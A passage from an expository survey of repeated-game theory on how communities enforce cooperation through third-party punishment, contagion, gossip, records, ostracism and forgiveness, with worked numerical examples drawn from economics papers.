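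The circle is essential because a connected network without loops, called a tree, has one fewer link than players. If only one partner in each link has slack, at least one player has no slack anywhere and will cheat. That player's partners lose a relationship, some of them lose the slack they were relying on, and the network unravels. Lippert and Spagnolo compare this to how cooperation unravels when players know which round of a repeated game is the last.

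*The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi, 1999) models three countries that set tariffs on each other's goods every period. In each pair, the more powerful country is the one that would lose less from a trade war. When power is balanced, multilateral enforcement does no better than bilateral enforcement, for the same reason as in the irrelevance theorem: a country that expects punishment from both partners will cheat both, so the gain and the loss both double. When power is unbalanced, multilateral enforcement sustains higher payoffs, because the threat of losses in the relationship where a country is weak can restrain it in the relationship where it is strong.

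In the extreme case, trade runs in a circle, with A selling only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. If B puts a tariff on A's goods, A cannot retaliate because it buys nothing from B. Bilateral enforcement therefore cannot reduce tariffs at all. But C buys from B, so C can protect A by threatening to tax B's goods. *The Value of Multilateral Trade Liberalization and the Need for Third-Party Sanction* reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which only circular concessions can benefit some countries without hurting others. Those concessions break down if only the victims can punish.

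Maggi finds that A can pay B to keep its tariff low, but that such payments cannot fully replace the third country. Let G be what B gains per period from the tariff and L what an exporter loses per period when its buyer imposes one. Under multilateral enforcement, a country that cheats gains G per period starting now but loses L per period starting next period, so it complies if G ≤ δL. With a payment Y and no third country, B complies only if G ≤ δY, and A keeps paying only if Y ≤ δL. Together these require G ≤ δ²L. At δ = 0.8, multilateral enforcement can restrain a country whose gain from the tariff is up to 80 percent of the exporter's loss, while bilateral enforcement with payments can do so only up to 64 percent.

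Maggi's result also suggests that third parties need to step in only selectively, to deter strong countries from exploiting weak ones. If countries differ only slightly in power, multilateral enforcement adds little and may not justify having every country monitor all the others. Maggi notes that members of the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, GATT, had never openly imposed multilateral sanctions. Maggi argues from a handful of disputes that the implicit threat of such sanctions had still restrained strong countries, but acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal.

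Players can also differ in patience. According to Nava's *Repeated Games and Networks* (2015), Haag and Lagunoff (2007) found that group size did not affect the highest average level of cooperation when all players had the same discount factor. When discount factors differed, larger groups could cooperate more on average than smaller ones, at least over a certain range.

### Payoffs that do not simply add up

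So far, losing Bob has hurt Alice equally whether or not she still had Carol. Suppose instead that her satisfaction in each period is the square root of her total payoff, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. Let δ be 0.5 and let Bob and Carol be identical, with a temptation of 1.5 each. Cooperating with both gives Alice √2, or about 1.41, per period.

Under bilateral punishment, she can cheat Bob and keep Carol's cooperation. That raises her satisfaction today to √3.5, a gain of 0.46. Afterward she gets only 1 per period from Carol's cooperation, so she loses 0.41 per period, which at δ = 0.5 is also worth 0.41 today. Because she keeps Carol's cooperation, her loss is smaller than her gain, so she cheats. Under multilateral punishment, her best deviation is to cheat both, which gains her 0.82 today but loses her future satisfaction worth 1.41, so she stays honest. Punishment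 by the third party changes her choice even though the two games are identical and everyone sees every action. With only one partner, she would have been honest under bilateral punishment too, so bilateral punishment can sustain cooperation in one relationship alone but not in both together.

*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* applies this reasoning to firms. Managers' incentives, taxes and imperfect financial markets can make a firm value an extra unit of profit less when its profits in other markets are high. Competing with the same rivals in several markets then always makes collusion easier, and may make it possible in every market when it would otherwise be possible in none.

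Sometimes a victim cannot punish one partner without hurting the others. Nava describes games in which a player must act the same way toward all neighbors, as a shop does when it charges every customer the same price. If one neighbor defects on the player at the center of such a network, that player can retaliate only by defecting on everyone. With enough cooperative neighbors, the player prefers to let the defection pass, so the threat of permanent retaliation is not credible.

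### Evidence that is noisy

The theorem's last condition is that everyone observes every action. If Bob can't tell whether Alice refused to cooperate or was unable to, a group of her partners can find out sooner than he can alone by pooling what they see.

Suppose, as before, that an honest player is unable to help a fifth of the time. If Alice is honest, she will leave about 20 of every 100 requests unanswered, give or take about 4. A group that shuns her only when more than 40 go unanswered will punish an honest Alice less than once in 100,000 sets of 100 requests, whereas Bob, if he punishes her after a single unanswered request, would be wrong a fifth of the time. But under the group's rule Alice could refuse a few extra people unnoticed, and a good scheme has to prevent this. Lippert and Spagnolo cite a result by Matsushima (2001) that firms meeting in enough markets can collude efficiently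 under almost the same conditions as when they observe each other perfectly. However, the group must pool what its members see.

### The calendar as an assumption

The theorem's condition that relationships be identical gets most of the attention, because modelers choose payoffs deliberately but often choose the timing of meetings for convenience. The table shows what several of the models assume, and what follows if relationships are identical, payoffs are additive and everyone sees everything.

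| Model | Who can meet at the same time | Do third parties strengthen enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Bendor and Mookherjee | Everybody, every period | No |
| Lippert and Spagnolo | All connected partners, every period | No |
| Maggi | All three countries, every period | No |
| Jackson and colleagues | One pair per period | Yes |
| Ali and Miller | One pair at each random moment | Yes |
| Çelebi | One pair per period | Yes |

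Under bilateral punishment, only the product p̂ · δ/(1 − δ) matters, so these differences in timing have no effect. The product is about 0.5 both when partners ask each other for help in every period and δ is 1/3, and when they ask rarely, with p̂ = 0.008 and δ = 0.984. In both cases, two people can sustain a favor worth 5 if it costs at most about 1.67.

When each player has nine such partners and all of them punish a refusal, the limit is still 1.67 if all nine ask in every period, but it rises to 4.09 if they ask rarely and one at a time. So although the two models are equivalent under bilateral enforcement, punishment by other partners raises the limit only in the second.

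Which assumption fits depends on the dealings. Requests for lifts and babysitting mostly come one at a time. Loans made at planting time tend to fall due together after the harvest, and a farmer who owes nine similar neighbors can default on all of them in the same week. Even if the whole village would shun a defaulter, the farmer has no more reason to repay than if each lender acted alone. If the due dates were spread over the year, the threat of being shunned by the whole village would give the farmer more reason to repay.

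## How can a community punish when each person sees only their own dealings?

A whole village can shun a defaulter only if everyone in it learns of the default. In a larger town, most people see only their own dealings, and some may not even know who they are dealing with. Bob knows that somebody cheated him, but Carol does not, even though her threat to leave was supposed to deter the cheating.

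### Contagion among strangers

Kandori showed that a community can sometimes punish even when nobody recognizes anybody. As in the previous section's town, N people pair up at random in each period to play the prisoner's dilemma, and cheating a cooperator again gives the cheater 1 + g and the victim −l. Each person sees what the partner did, but not who the partner was or what happened in other pairs. If Alice cheats, nobody can ostracize her, and even her victim can't refuse her the next time they meet.

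Under contagion, people cooperate until they take part in a meeting where somebody defects, and then they defect on everyone. Suppose Alice defects on a stranger. In the next period, she and the stranger both defect, and each probably meets a cooperator, so four people defect in the period after that. In a town of 100, the number of defectors in successive periods is roughly 2, 4, 8, 15, 28, 49, 74 and 93. Alice is affected little at first, since she still has a 93 percent chance of meeting a cooperator when there are 8 defectors. When there are 74, that chance is about 26 percent.

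If g = 1, Alice gets 2 from each cooperator she cheats. If she defects in every period, she will cheat about six people before the town stops cooperating, and then get nothing. If she cooperates, she gets 1 in every period. Cooperating is better if δ is at least about 0.89. The table compares this threshold with those for bilateral punishment, which requires people to recognize their partners, and for a town where everybody hears of a defection at once.

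| People in the town | Cooperators Alice can cheat before contagion stops her | Lowest δ, bilateral | Lowest δ, contagion | Lowest δ, instant news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 6 | 0.99 | 0.894 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | 0.999999 | 0.965 | 0.5 |

The number of defectors nearly doubles each period until they are a large part of the town, so the time contagion takes grows with the logarithm of N. Making the town ten thousand times larger only roughly triples that time. Wolitzky reports that contagion can sustain cooperation when (1 − δ)·log N is small. Players care about roughly the next 1/(1 − δ) periods, so contagion must get back to the cheat well within that time.

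### Why anyone would pass it on

The table covers only Alice's incentive not to start the contagion. Her victim must also be willing to spread it. Suppose a stranger cheats Bob in the first period. Bob concludes that only one other person is defecting, so his next partner will almost certainly cooperate. If he defects on that partner, he gains g, but he also creates another defector and hastens the collapse of cooperation. If he is patient, he may prefer to keep cooperating, in which case Alice has less to fear from cheating.

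In the slides *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) explains how Kandori dealt with this. If l is large enough, Bob defects out of caution, because cooperating with another defector would hurt him badly. But the required l becomes implausibly large as the town grows. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a solution that works for any positive g and l, provided players are patient enough.

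Ellison proposed making the punishment milder. An additional defector does the most damage when there are no others, because once defection has spread, the existing defectors would soon reach the same people anyway. So if the punishment is just severe enough to leave Alice indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion, Bob, who knows that one is already under way, strictly prefers to defect too.

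An amnesty can soften the punishment. At the end of each period everybody sees the same random number, such as a lottery result, and if it falls in a certain range, they all go back to cooperating. In the town of 100 with δ = 0.99, the right chance of an amnesty is about 10 percent per period. Ellison also showed how to do without the lottery. The town could treat periods 0, 11, 22 and so on as one game, periods 1, 12, 23 and so on as another, and let a defection in one game affect only later rounds of that game. Rounds of the same game are then eleven periods apart, so players discount the next one by a factor of 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895, just above the threshold in the table.

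Contagion also requires that defecting give a higher immediate payoff whatever the partner does. Refusing a favor always saves c, but refusing to buy from a shop benefits the buyer only if the seller would cheat her. A buyer cheated by one seller expects the next to be honest, so she would lose by staying away. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) extended contagion to such games by adding a long opening phase in which nobody reacts to cheating. When the phase ends, a cheated buyer can believe that the cheating began long ago and has since affected many others, so she expects to lose little by staying away.

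### Mistakes and bad apples

Under Kandori's rule, a single accidental defection sets off a contagion of defection. Amnesties limit the damage, and Ellison showed that cooperation survives if each player defects by accident with a small enough probability. How small depends on the size of the town, because if the error rate stays fixed while the town grows, somebody errs in nearly every period. Fudenberg and Wolitzky argue in *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* that models built for small amounts of noise are ill-suited to substantial noise. In their own model, two partners who both cooperate still fail with some probability, so an honest partner can look like a cheat.

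People who always defect do more harm than people who sometimes slip, because they start a new contagion right after every amnesty. Ellison had warned that contagion would break down if one player were "crazy" and always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved the much stronger result that if each player is such a "bad type" with some fixed probability, however small, cooperation among strangers disappears as the group grows. This holds in every equilibrium, not just contagion, however patient the players are.

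The proof considers what happens if Alice imitates a bad type without being one. If the town contains 100 real bad types, everyone else will behave exactly as they would if there were 101. In a large town, 100 and 101 are almost equally likely, so people cannot respond much to the difference without also responding to chance. Alice can therefore defect forever without much effect on how others treat her. Since defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating against the same behavior, she would do it unless her equilibrium strategy were already to defect nearly all the time.

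With g = l = 1 and 1 percent bad types, their bound implies that the other players can cooperate at most about 16 percent of the time in a town of 10,000 and about 1.6 percent in a city of a million. If the expected number of bad types in the town is only one, the bound is above 100 percent and rules nothing out. The result also requires enough uncertainty about the number of bad types. If everyone knew that the number was even, for instance, a single extra defector would stand out.

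The theorem holds even if everybody observes every action, because nobody in an anonymous game can punish a particular person. The town can only punish by cooperating less with everyone, and it would have to do so too often.

### When people know their partners

If people recognize and remember each other, Bob can refuse to cooperate with Alice and still cooperate with Carol. A few bad types then do little harm, because each of them cheats each partner once and then loses that partner. Sugaya and Wolitzky show in *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2021) that bilateral triggers sustain cooperation between the other players when (1 − δ)N is small.

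That quantity measures how rarely a particular pair meets within the time the players care about. In a town of 10,000 with δ = 0.99, it is 100, so Alice would lose little if Bob refused to cooperate with her.

Somebody other than Bob must then punish Alice, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this also fails if players communicate only through their actions. As (1 − δ)N grows, average payoffs fall to what everybody gets from mutual defection. Punishing the whole community does not work because of the bad types, so the punishment must target Alice. But Bob can pass information to Carol only by cooperating with her or not, and that one bit has to stand for everything he knows about thousands of people. Keeping track of N people's conduct this way takes a number of periods proportional to N, which is too long for the threat of punishment to deter Alice.

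The theorem describes very large populations. With g = l = 1, δ = 0.99 and 1 percent bad types, the proof's upper bound on how often the other players cooperate is about 28 percent in a city of a million and about 3 percent in a population of 100 million. In a town of 10,000, the bound rules out no level of cooperation, though the true limit may be lower. Some cooperation is possible if the group grows with patience so that (1 − δ)N stays constant.

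### What gossip adds

If partners can talk before they play, each person can keep a blacklist of people believed to have cheated an honest partner. When two people meet, they exchange lists, and each cooperates unless their own list includes the other. If Alice cheats Bob, he adds her name to his list and tells his next partner, and in the following period both of them pass it on. Alice can keep quiet about herself, but this barely slows the news. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it almost certainly reaches everybody within a number of periods proportional to log N, so cooperation is again possible when (1 − δ)·log N is small.

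Gossip sustains cooperation under the same condition as contagion, and in this model it spreads no faster. But gossip also identifies the defectors, so the community can ostracize them. A town with 100 bad types ends up ostracizing those 100 people, and cooperation among the rest does not collapse.

A blacklist must mark each person as guilty or not, so in a town of 10,000 it contains up to 10,000 bits, while an action contains one. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if partners could choose only from a short list of fixed messages, cooperation would fail in large populations, just as it does without talk. A signal about the town's average behavior, or about a few people chosen at random, would not be enough either.

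No form of word of mouth can sustain cooperation when (1 − δ)·log N is large. If news passes only between people who meet in pairs, the number who know of a defection can at most double each period, from 2 after one period to 1,024 after ten. In a population so large that news takes longer to spread than the players care about, nobody has a reason to cooperate.

Even if people report honestly, which they may not want to do, the simple blacklist has two flaws. First, Carol would end up on lists herself for refusing Alice, unless the rule is to list only people who defected on a partner who cooperated. The second flaw is harder to fix. If Carol hears so many names that she comes to believe nearly everybody is a bad type, she would rather cheat when she meets one of the few honest people left, because the two will hardly ever meet again. Others may worry that she believes this, or that she suspects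 them of believing it, and cooperation can break down even though most people are honest. This is very unlikely, so Sugaya and Wolitzky call the blacklist an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. They also construct an exact equilibrium, where players cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are honest, but its strategies are far more complicated than anything a village would use.

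Identifying people is not always enough to sustain cooperation. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) considers voluntary contributions to a public good in a large population where some people never contribute. Contributions fail even if the group can reward contributors by name, but they become possible if the group can penalize those who do not contribute.

### Records instead of conversation

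A record that travels with a person can replace gossip, depending on what the record contains. Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if everybody carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a license, and the community updates the labels systematically.

Suppose a person's record lists only their own actions. If Carol refuses Alice because Alice is a known cheat, Carol's record shows the same refusal as if she had refused an honest partner. Let R be how much better off Carol will be in the future if her record shows cooperation instead of defection today. She cooperates with a cooperator only if R is at least g, the gain from cheating. She defects on a defector only if R is at most l, the loss from being cheated. Both conditions can hold only if g is no greater than l. In the favor game, a refusal saves c no matter who asks, so R would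 have to equal c exactly.

Recording what the partner did as well removes the problem. In the scheme Wolitzky describes, a person keeps a good record by cooperating with people with good records and defecting on those with bad ones. The record of a meeting then shows whether a defection was a punishment. This works even in an infinite population, where contagion and gossip fail because Alice will never meet anybody who has heard of her.

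These schemes assume that somebody updates the records correctly. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, drops that assumption and studies strangers who can add to their own records.

### News among fixed neighbors

Most people deal repeatedly with the same few partners rather than meeting partners at random, so Alice needs to worry only about whether her own partners find out that she cheated. In the triangle from the first section, the ceiling on effort was about 13 if Carol had to hear of the cheating from Bob. Contagion gives the same ceiling without Bob telling her anything. If he shirks when he next meets Carol, she then shirks on Alice.

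Ali and Miller measure how slowly the news travels by a quantity they call viscosity. After Alice cheats Bob, she can also cheat Carol if she meets her before Carol has been affected. The viscosity for Carol is the chance of this, discounted for the time it takes. In the triangle it is λ/(r + 2λ), which is about 0.48 when λ/r is 10, as before. Alice should therefore expect to cheat 1.48 partners instead of one, and she weighs that against losing both. With effort costs as before, the condition for effort a is

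(1 + a)(1 + 0.48) ≤ 1 + 2λ/r = 21

which gives a maximum of about 13.2.

The calculation is just as simple in a larger clique, a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. When m people, including Alice, are already defecting, each is equally likely to reach the next person first, so Alice does so with probability 1/m. If she has d partners, she therefore cheats about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d of them on average, or slightly less after discounting. With nine partners, that is about 2.8. Her gain from cheating grows slowly with the size of the clique, while her potential loss grows in proportion to it.

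| Partners each person has in a clique | Partners Alice expects to cheat (discounted) | Maximum effort, contagion | Maximum effort, instant news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 13.2 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 16.2 | 30 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 19.0 | 40 |
| 9 | 2.80 | 31.5 | 90 |

The arrangement of links matters as well as their number. Suppose six people stand in a circle, each linked to the two beside them. If Alice cheats Bob, the news must pass through three other people before it reaches her other partner, so the maximum effort is only 10.3. If the same six people form two triangles, each still has two partners, but the maximum is 13.2. In a very long circle, it would fall to 10. It is also 10 if Bob and Carol are each linked only to Alice, because news of how she treats one can never reach the other.

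Ali and Miller's main theorem generalizes the comparison by showing that if nobody can have more than d partners, no network does better than separate cliques of d + 1 people. In a clique, all of Alice's partners are linked directly to each other, so the routes between them are as short as possible. Finding the best equilibrium is usually too hard for networks that are not cliques, so Ali and Miller instead use the condition, which every equilibrium must meet, that Alice must not gain by shirking on everybody from now on. This condition puts an upper limit on how well any network can do. Contagion reaches the limit in a clique, and because it leaves Alice exactly indifferent about cheating, Ellison's argument ensures that her victims will pass the cheating on.

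The theorem covers equilibria in which each pair's behavior stays the same over time as long as nobody cheats. It leaves out schemes in which, say, Carol raises the stakes with Alice whenever Carol has recently seen Bob. Ali and Miller acknowledge that such schemes might provide stronger incentives, but doubt they would be easy to construct.

Cliques have an advantage because Alice deals only with her own partners. In *Repeated Games Played in a Network* (Kinateder 2006), everybody plays one joint game and reports truthfully, and news of each action travels one link per period. People far from Alice can also punish her in a joint game, so it matters how long the news takes to reach them. Cooperation therefore depends on the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two people who are farthest apart, and not on whether a person's neighbors are linked to each other.

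### The most a network can support

Wolitzky solved a related model in 2013. Each player i chooses one level of cooperation, aᵢ, which costs that player aᵢ and gives every other player a benefit f(aᵢ). The benefit rises with aᵢ, but by less and less. Everybody benefits from everybody, as with work on a shared path, but players see only what their neighbors do. The highest levels of cooperation that the network can support are the largest numbers that satisfy, for every player i,

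aᵢ = (1 − δ) · Σⱼ Σₜ δᵗ · πⱼᵢₜ · f(aⱼ)

where the first sum is over the other players and the second over periods t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The term πⱼᵢₜ is the probability that, t periods after player i cheats, the news has reached player j through a chain of people who saw each other's actions.

The left side is what a player saves per period by ceasing to cooperate, and the right side is what the player loses as the others find out and stop too. On a fixed network, news moves one link per period, so π is 0 until t equals the distance between the two players and 1 from then on. The formula then simplifies to

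aᵢ = Σⱼ δ^(distance from i to j) · f(aⱼ)

Suppose δ = 0.5 and f(a) = 2a/(1 + a). In a triangle, each person is one link from the other two, so a = 0.5 · 2 · f(a), which gives a = 1. This is also the level at which the three are best off as a group.

Now remove the link between Alice and Carol, so that the three form a line with Bob in the middle. If Alice stops cooperating, Bob reacts in the next period but Carol only in the one after, and the formula gives

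- Alice and Carol: a = 0.5 · f(Bob's level) + 0.25 · f(a), which comes to about 0.63
- Bob: a = 0.5 · 2 · f(Alice's level), which comes to about 0.77

Alice and Carol both see what Bob does, as they did in the triangle. He still cooperates less than before, because they now do less for him and he has less to lose.

In Wolitzky's model, the line supports some cooperation by Alice that Bob alone could not enforce, whereas in Ali and Miller's model a line adds nothing to bilateral punishment. Carol's work in Wolitzky's model benefits Alice even though the two are not linked, so Carol can punish Alice by stopping. Wolitzky assumes that Alice can't infer what Carol does from her own payoff, since otherwise Alice would observe Carol's work without a link.

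Wolitzky proved that no player's average level of cooperation can exceed the formula's level in any equilibrium, and that contagion achieves these levels for everyone at once. The proof requires that people know who can observe whom in each period. The result also implies that central players cooperate at least as much as players on the edge of the network if everybody values everybody else's work equally. A player is more central if they have more people at every distance and their contacts do too.

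## Will third parties report a cheat and carry out the punishment?

Contagion requires no communication, because people react only to what happens to them. Ostracism punishes only the cheater, but if Alice cheats Bob, he has to tell Carol, and Carol has to give up a partner who has done her no harm. The blacklists in the previous section work only if people are willing to do both.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

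Bob keeps quiet because of Carol, not to protect Alice. Ali and Miller explain why with the triangle from the first section, where each pair meets about once a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. Two people alone can sustain an effort of 10, and all three could sustain about 13.2 if Bob always told Carol the truth.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol work at 13.2, and Alice shirks on Bob. Bob then meets Carol, who hasn't heard about it. If he tells her, both shun Alice permanently. With only their own relationship at stake, Bob and Carol can then sustain only 10. Bob gets 10 at this meeting, and his future meetings with Carol are worth another 100, for a total of 110. If he says nothing, Carol works at 13.2 and he can shirk on her, which gives him 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188, immediately. He does better to hide the news and cheat, even if Carol never works with him again.

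Honest reporting is worthwhile only if a + a² is at most 110, where a is the normal effort. So a can be at most 10, which Bob and Carol could have sustained without Alice's help. In the triangle, then, people report honestly only when their reports don't increase the effort that can be sustained.

Carol trusted Bob with an effort of 13.2 because he had two partners to lose. Once Alice is ostracized, he has only one, and he learns this before Carol does. Ostracism punishes Alice, but it also weakens Bob's incentive to cooperate with Carol.

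Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism never does better than bilateral enforcement, however large the community. This is less obvious in a group of ten, where Bob still has eight other partners after Alice cheats him. The proof considers an extreme case in which everyone else has cheated Bob since he last met Carol. Permanent ostracism requires innocent people to tell each other everything, so he should report all eight. He and Carol would then be the last two in good standing and could sustain an effort of only 10. If he hides the cheating, she works at the normal effort, and he gains by shirking whenever that effort is above 10.

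This is a demanding test because eight betrayals between two meetings would be very unusual. The theorem does not cover a scheme in which Bob reports one betrayal but would hide eight.

With favors of fixed size, ostracism fails even if nobody hides a cheat. In the ten-player example at δ = 0.9, where a player needs four partners to have a reason to help, the group can expel five cheats but not a sixth. Ostracism keeps working after any number of expulsions only if two people can cooperate alone, and then bilateral enforcement is enough. Ali and Miller let effort vary so that Bob and Carol can always cooperate at some level, which leaves reporting as the only obstacle.

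In the model, people can also withhold evidence but cannot invent it. Allowing lies would only give Bob more ways to deceive Carol. Extra chances to talk do not help either, because if everybody except Carol has cheated Bob, he still has a reason to hide it from her. Carol could reward Bob for informing, but this does not help much if their relationship alone has to sustain the reward. When the two partners are in identical positions, Bob still cannot earn more from Carol than he could under the best bilateral arrangement.

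If Carol knew when Alice and Bob had last met, she could ask Bob for proof of how the meeting went and treat silence as a sign of trouble. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could make their meetings known by signing a time-stamped document before each one and filing it publicly. But this works only if partners can also prove what happened when they met. Otherwise Alice and Bob would both certify that they had worked as agreed, since each would like to cheat Carol next.

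### Trades in which only one side can cheat

In the triangle, everyone is tempted to shirk. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller show how much depends on this. A buyer pays a price p for a good that is worth q to the buyer and costs the seller c(q). If they act at the same time, the buyer can withhold the money and the seller can withhold the good. When only the partner reacts to cheating, they both behave honestly if

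- Buyer: q ≤ (q − p)(1 + λ/r)
- Seller: p ≤ (p − c(q))(1 + λ/r)

By the buyer's condition, the price can be at most a fraction λ/(r + λ) of the good's value. By the seller's condition, the cost can be at most the same fraction of the price. Together they give the bilateral benchmark:

c(q)/q ≤ [λ/(r + λ)]²

If a pair trades once a decade and the discount rate is 10 percent, the fraction is one half, so the good can cost at most a quarter of what it is worth. Better goods cost more relative to their value, so this cap on cost also limits quality. Permanent ostracism cannot raise the cap, for the same reason as in the triangle.

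Now let the buyer pay first. A buyer who underpays gets nothing, so only the seller is tempted to cheat. For a single pair, the limit on c(q)/q rises from a quarter to a half. If the seller has B buyers who report honestly, it rises further, to

[Bλ − (B − 1)·r·v]/(r + Bλ)

where v is the chance, discounted for time, that the seller reaches another buyer before the news does. With ten buyers who each trade once a decade, the limit is 91 percent if news is instant and 50 percent if it never arrives.

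Buyers can now report honestly. A buyer whom nine sellers have cheated is no more tempted than before to cheat the tenth, so telling the tenth seller does no harm. Reaching the limit, however, requires a price equal to the good's full value, because sellers then have the most to lose. Buyers gain nothing from trade at that price, so they have no reason to lie but also no reason to report, and even a small cost of reporting could stop them from doing so.

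Fear of retaliation can also keep people from reporting a cheat. Wolitzky reports that on eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers often posted their ratings shortly after the buyer's, especially when both were negative. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers are rated.

### Letting the cheat back in

If Bob expects Alice to return to good standing one day, the prospect of cooperating with her again gives him a reason not to cheat Carol in the meantime, since he may still be an outcast when Alice comes back. In Ali and Miller's 2016 paper, each person has a separate public lottery, and a cheat is treated as innocent again when their lottery comes up.

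A simplified calculation shows how much this can add. Suppose that ten people meet each other about once a year on average, that eight of them have cheated, and that Bob and Carol are the last two innocents. Forgiveness arrives at a rate of μ per year, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, everyone learns of any new cheating at once. If Bob shirks on Carol, he loses her cooperation until he is forgiven. He also loses the cooperation of each of the other eight during any time when they are back in good standing and he is not. The highest effort that he and Carol can sustain is then

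9/(r + μ) − 8/(r + 2μ)

At a discount rate of 10 percent, this is 90 − 80 = 10 without forgiveness, which is the bilateral level, and 60 − 40 = 20 if exile lasts 20 years on average (μ = 0.05). Forgiveness weakens the punishment for a first offense but doubles the effort that the last two innocents can sustain.

The gain depends on group size. With three people, the same calculation gives less than 10 at any rate of forgiveness, and with four it gives at most about 10.7. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism beats permanent ostracism if r is less than 2λ(n − 3), where n is the number of people. A group of three can never meet this condition, but larger groups do if their members deal with each other often enough. The lotteries must also be separate, because if everyone returned on the same day, Bob would lose nothing with Alice by cheating Carol, and the scheme would be no better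 than bilateral enforcement.

The scheme also removes Bob's reason to hide Alice's cheating. Innocent people always put the same effort into working with each other, whether or not there are outcasts, so telling Carol about Alice does not reduce what Bob gets from Carol. Alice cannot slow the news by behaving well toward others, because Bob, her first victim, spreads it. So once she has cheated him, she goes on cheating until she is forgiven.

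Lippert and Spagnolo (2011), in *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, make a similar case against permanent contagion. Talk can travel faster than defection, but if Bob tells Carol that contagion has begun, she starts defecting on him too, so he would rather keep quiet and cheat her. Under a temporary punishment, people have a reason to talk. One of the schemes they study, "multilateral repentance", punishes the cheat for a while and keeps cooperation going among the innocent. In their model, favors have a fixed size and partners deal on a regular schedule, so the case for forgiveness does not depend on Ali and Miller's adjustable efforts and random meetings.

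In *Seeking Relationship Support*, Miller and Tan (2021) keep the cheat in the community throughout. After Alice shirks on Bob, she has to work hard for him whenever they meet, and he does just enough in return to keep her willing. When Carol hears of it, she treats Alice the same way. Bob and Carol keep working with each other at the usual high level, and neither expects to earn less than before, so they lose nothing by telling the truth. Alice must also move first when she meets Bob, so he can withhold his effort immediately if she shirks again.

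Miller and Tan call this multilateral restitution. It works on any link that belongs to a triangle, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Each person needs to know only who their own partners are and which of those partners deal with each other. People keep Alice on because her work is valuable to them, and that value also affects whether they will carry out the punishment.

### Making peace with the cheat

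Even if Carol learns that Alice cheated, shunning Alice means giving up a good partner. Similarly, if a group does better with more members, expelling a cheat also hurts those who stay, so the cheat may doubt that they will do it. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989), an early treatment of this problem, concludes that ostracism can still promote cooperation, even when the game has a fixed number of rounds.

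One answer is to punish the people who fail to punish, as in the norm that Masson and colleagues study. Carol then drops Alice to protect her own place in the community. But if she helps Alice anyway, the others are supposed to drop both of them, which makes it even more tempting for everyone to overlook the cheating.

Economists call such a change of plan renegotiation. After cheating Bob, Alice proposes to Carol that the two of them keep cooperating. If Carol would agree, Alice can foresee this before she cheats, so she expects to lose only Bob's cooperation.

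If Alice cheats Bob, she might have to pay Carol to side with her. Wolitzky describes a 2009 model of informal lending by Karlan and colleagues that allows such payments. Suppose Alice's friendship with Bob is worth 2 to each of them, hers with Carol is worth 5, and Carol's with Bob is worth 1. The most that Bob can safely lend Alice is 3, which is the 2 she would lose with his friendship plus the 1 she would have to pay Carol for losing Bob too. If he lent her 5, she could default, make both of those sacrifices, and still come out 2 ahead, even though losing both friends would have deprived her of 7. Carol's friendship with Alice therefore protects Bob only up to the value of Carol's friendship with him.

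### Social quilts

Jackson and colleagues ask which networks of favors survive renegotiation. Everybody sees every request and refusal, and favors have a fixed size. If Alice refuses Bob, they lose their link permanently, but players can renegotiate all other relationships. As before, m is the number of links a player must stand to lose to have a reason to help. In the ten-player example, m falls from 4 at δ = 0.9 to 2 at δ = 0.95.

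Having m links is no longer enough to keep Alice honest, because she considers which network the others will settle on if she refuses to help Bob. Wolitzky describes this as the largest network that remains without the broken link and is itself safe from renegotiation. Alice helps Bob only if she would have at least m fewer links in that network than she has now. The definition is recursive and can be worked out by starting from the smallest networks.

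Suppose m = 2 and Alice, Bob and Carol form a triangle. If Alice refuses Bob a favor, she and Bob each have one link left, to Carol. Nobody does a favor to save a single link, so those links fail too. Alice would lose both her links by refusing, so she helps Bob.

With Dave added, the four can form a square in which Alice is linked to Bob, Bob to Carol, Carol to Dave, and Dave to Alice. If Alice refuses Bob, the remaining links form a line, the people at its ends have one link each, and the line unravels. Alice again loses two links, so the square is renegotiation-proof. But Carol and Dave lose all their links because of a quarrel between two other people. Jackson and colleagues rule this out by requiring that when a link breaks, only the two people involved and their mutual friends may lose links.

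Two triangles that share a link fail for a different reason. Suppose Carol and Dave are linked to each other, and both are linked to Alice and to Bob. If Carol refuses Alice, Alice drops out, but Carol, Dave and Bob still form a triangle. Carol loses only one of her three links, so she refuses.

Two triangles that share only one person can sustain cooperation. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol form one triangle, and Carol, Dave and Erin form the other. If Carol refuses Alice, she loses her relationships with both Alice and Bob, which is enough to deter her, and nothing changes for Dave and Erin.

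Jackson and colleagues prove that networks meeting both requirements must be "social quilts", which are made of cliques of m + 1 players. Cliques may share single members, and they join in a tree-like pattern without larger loops. Wolitzky's survey describes cliques of m players, but this must be a slip, because each member would then have only m − 1 links to lose. For m = 2 the cliques are triangles. Whenever m is at least 2, any two partners have a friend in common. Jackson and colleagues found this to be true of most links in their survey of Indian villages.

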